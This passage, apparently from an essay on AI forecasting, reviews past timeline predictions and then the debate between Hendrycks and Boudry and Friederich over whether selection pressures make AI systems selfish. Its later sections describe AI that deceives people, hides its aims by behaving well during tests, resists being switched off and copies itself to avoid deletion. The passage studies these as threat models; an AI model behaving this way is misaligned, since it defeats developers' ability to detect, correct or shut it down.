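If AI matches people by 2029, Moravec will have been right to choose the 2020s, but for the wrong reason. He expected it to happen when a $1,000 computer could match a brain, but the leading models came out of data centers that cost billions. He was more accurate about how machines would learn. He foresaw that big machines at a factory would learn from large sets of examples, and that their owners would copy the results into many smaller machines.

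Cotra's record is closer to the reverse. She expected that applying more computing to methods much like those of 2020 would keep producing better AI, and so far it has, but her median date looks much too late. When John Crox put recent growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of her model, which also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably arrive before 2050. He reasoned that the current methods might succeed quickly or people would find new ones. The first now looks more likely, which counts against his expectation that those methods would stall. Models have learned to reason at length before they answer, but this added to the old approach rather than replacing it.

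Nobody has reached transformative AI and counted the operations it took, so we can't yet tell whether Cotra was right to base an estimate on the brain. Astral Codex Ten leans toward the view that Cotra's biology was sound and one economic assumption ruined the forecast. It adds that keeping only the anchor based on the brain, with a horizon of hours to days, would hardly have changed the result. This shows that the worm and genome comparisons contributed little, but not that the brain was the right basis. A forecaster who had chosen 10³⁵ operations for some other reason would have exactly the same record today.

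A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested a less flattering explanation: social pressure may have more or less fixed a respectable date in advance, so a better figure for algorithms would only have led to adjustments elsewhere. No one can test this by rerunning the report. But when estimates of the computing required can vary by a factor of 10²², a forecaster can reach almost any date in the century without making an obvious mistake. Yudkowsky later complained, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, that dates like these had controlled how Open Philanthropy spent its money.

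### Hendrycks on natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, used evolution to predict AI's character in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out the argument before they criticize it. It goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection acts on anything that varies, passes on its traits, and spreads faster or slower because of them.
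2. AI systems meet these conditions, since companies and countries compete to build and use the most effective ones.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, for example among relatives or between partners who can return a favor, and people will be neither to AIs that surpass them in everything.
4. AI systems will therefore tend to become selfish, which includes deceiving people and seeking power.

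A selfish AI here means one that tries to preserve or spread itself regardless of what its developers want. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the three conditions in the first step, but they deny that the conclusion follows, because of how AI meets each condition.

*Variation.* Companies offer many different models, and developers have published more than a million modified ones. But copies of a single model are practically identical, so selection can't favor one copy over another. Computers copy files almost perfectly, without the random errors cells make when they copy DNA, so new variants come mostly from developers, who make large changes on purpose. Hendrycks's conclusion also requires models to differ in how selfish they are, and developers who notice a selfish one can discard it.

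*Retention.* A fine-tuned model inherits most of its parent's traits. A new flagship model usually doesn't, because developers train it from scratch and carry over mainly code, data and techniques, many of them from competitors. This makes it harder for a trait to build up. Suppose competition adds one unit of selfishness in each generation, and half of the total passes to the next. The amount passed on never rises above one unit. If nine tenths passes on, the limit is nine units. The forecast therefore depends on the fraction retained, which nobody has measured.

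Some AI models gain far more users than others, but that doesn't mean selfishness helps them spread. A wolf that takes food from its rivals leaves more pups. AI models spread because people buy them, and people are less likely to buy a model that ignores their wishes.

### Dogs, airliners and hidden traits

Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domestic animals. Dogs meet all the conditions for natural selection, yet people have bred most of them to be gentle and may stop breeding a dog that bites. An animal is usually defined as domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI is domesticated in this sense because developers control how one model succeeds another, as when GPT-5 followed GPT-4. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws a conclusion that is true only of blind selection, which no one guides.

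This objection is strong because it identifies a difference that changes the result. But it is less reassuring than it may seem. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Hendrycks expects competition to override what people want. He predicts that companies that hand more decisions to AI will beat those that don't, and that each will feel forced to use the most effective system, however deceptive it is. Boudry and Friederich counter that competing airlines and manufacturers made flying much safer, because passengers wanted safety, regulators demanded it, and a bad accident could ruin a company. For example, Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy.

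The example shows that competition does not necessarily reward dangerous products. But a crash is hard to hide, while someone misled by an AI may never find out and may recommend it to friends. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors, because it has so many uses and even its makers don't fully understand how it works. They reply that breeders produced tame animals without knowing anything about genes, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

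Darwin wrote that in selective breeding, "man can act only on external and visible characters". Likewise, AI developers can select against selfishness only where they can see it. An AI that understood how they were testing it could behave well during the tests, and selection would then favor the systems that best hid their aims.

Boudry and Friederich call this objection nearly circular, because an AI must already be selfish to have something to hide. Their reply addresses where selfishness comes from, but not whether selection would remove it. Selfishness could arise by accident in training, or models could learn it from text written by humans, who are products of natural selection. Tests that catch only poorly hidden selfishness would then leave the rest. Whether that happens depends on how well developers can detect hidden aims, and dogs and wolves provide no evidence about that.

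There is another reason to expect AI to seek power besides Hendrycks's argument. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so a capable AI might resist being switched off even if selection had never favored such resistance. Boudry and Friederich leave that argument aside.

They agree with Hendrycks about one case, AI systems that begin to copy themselves without permission, as computer viruses do. Such systems would become feral, like farm animals that escape and choose their own mates, and copies that were better at getting computing power and avoiding deletion would spread at the expense of the others. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, says that Hendrycks's paper led him to take this danger more seriously. Selection would still require the copies to have heritable differences, and most computer viruses don't mutate. AI systems that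 could rewrite themselves might create such differences, but they might also plan their own changes, and then selection would no longer be blind.
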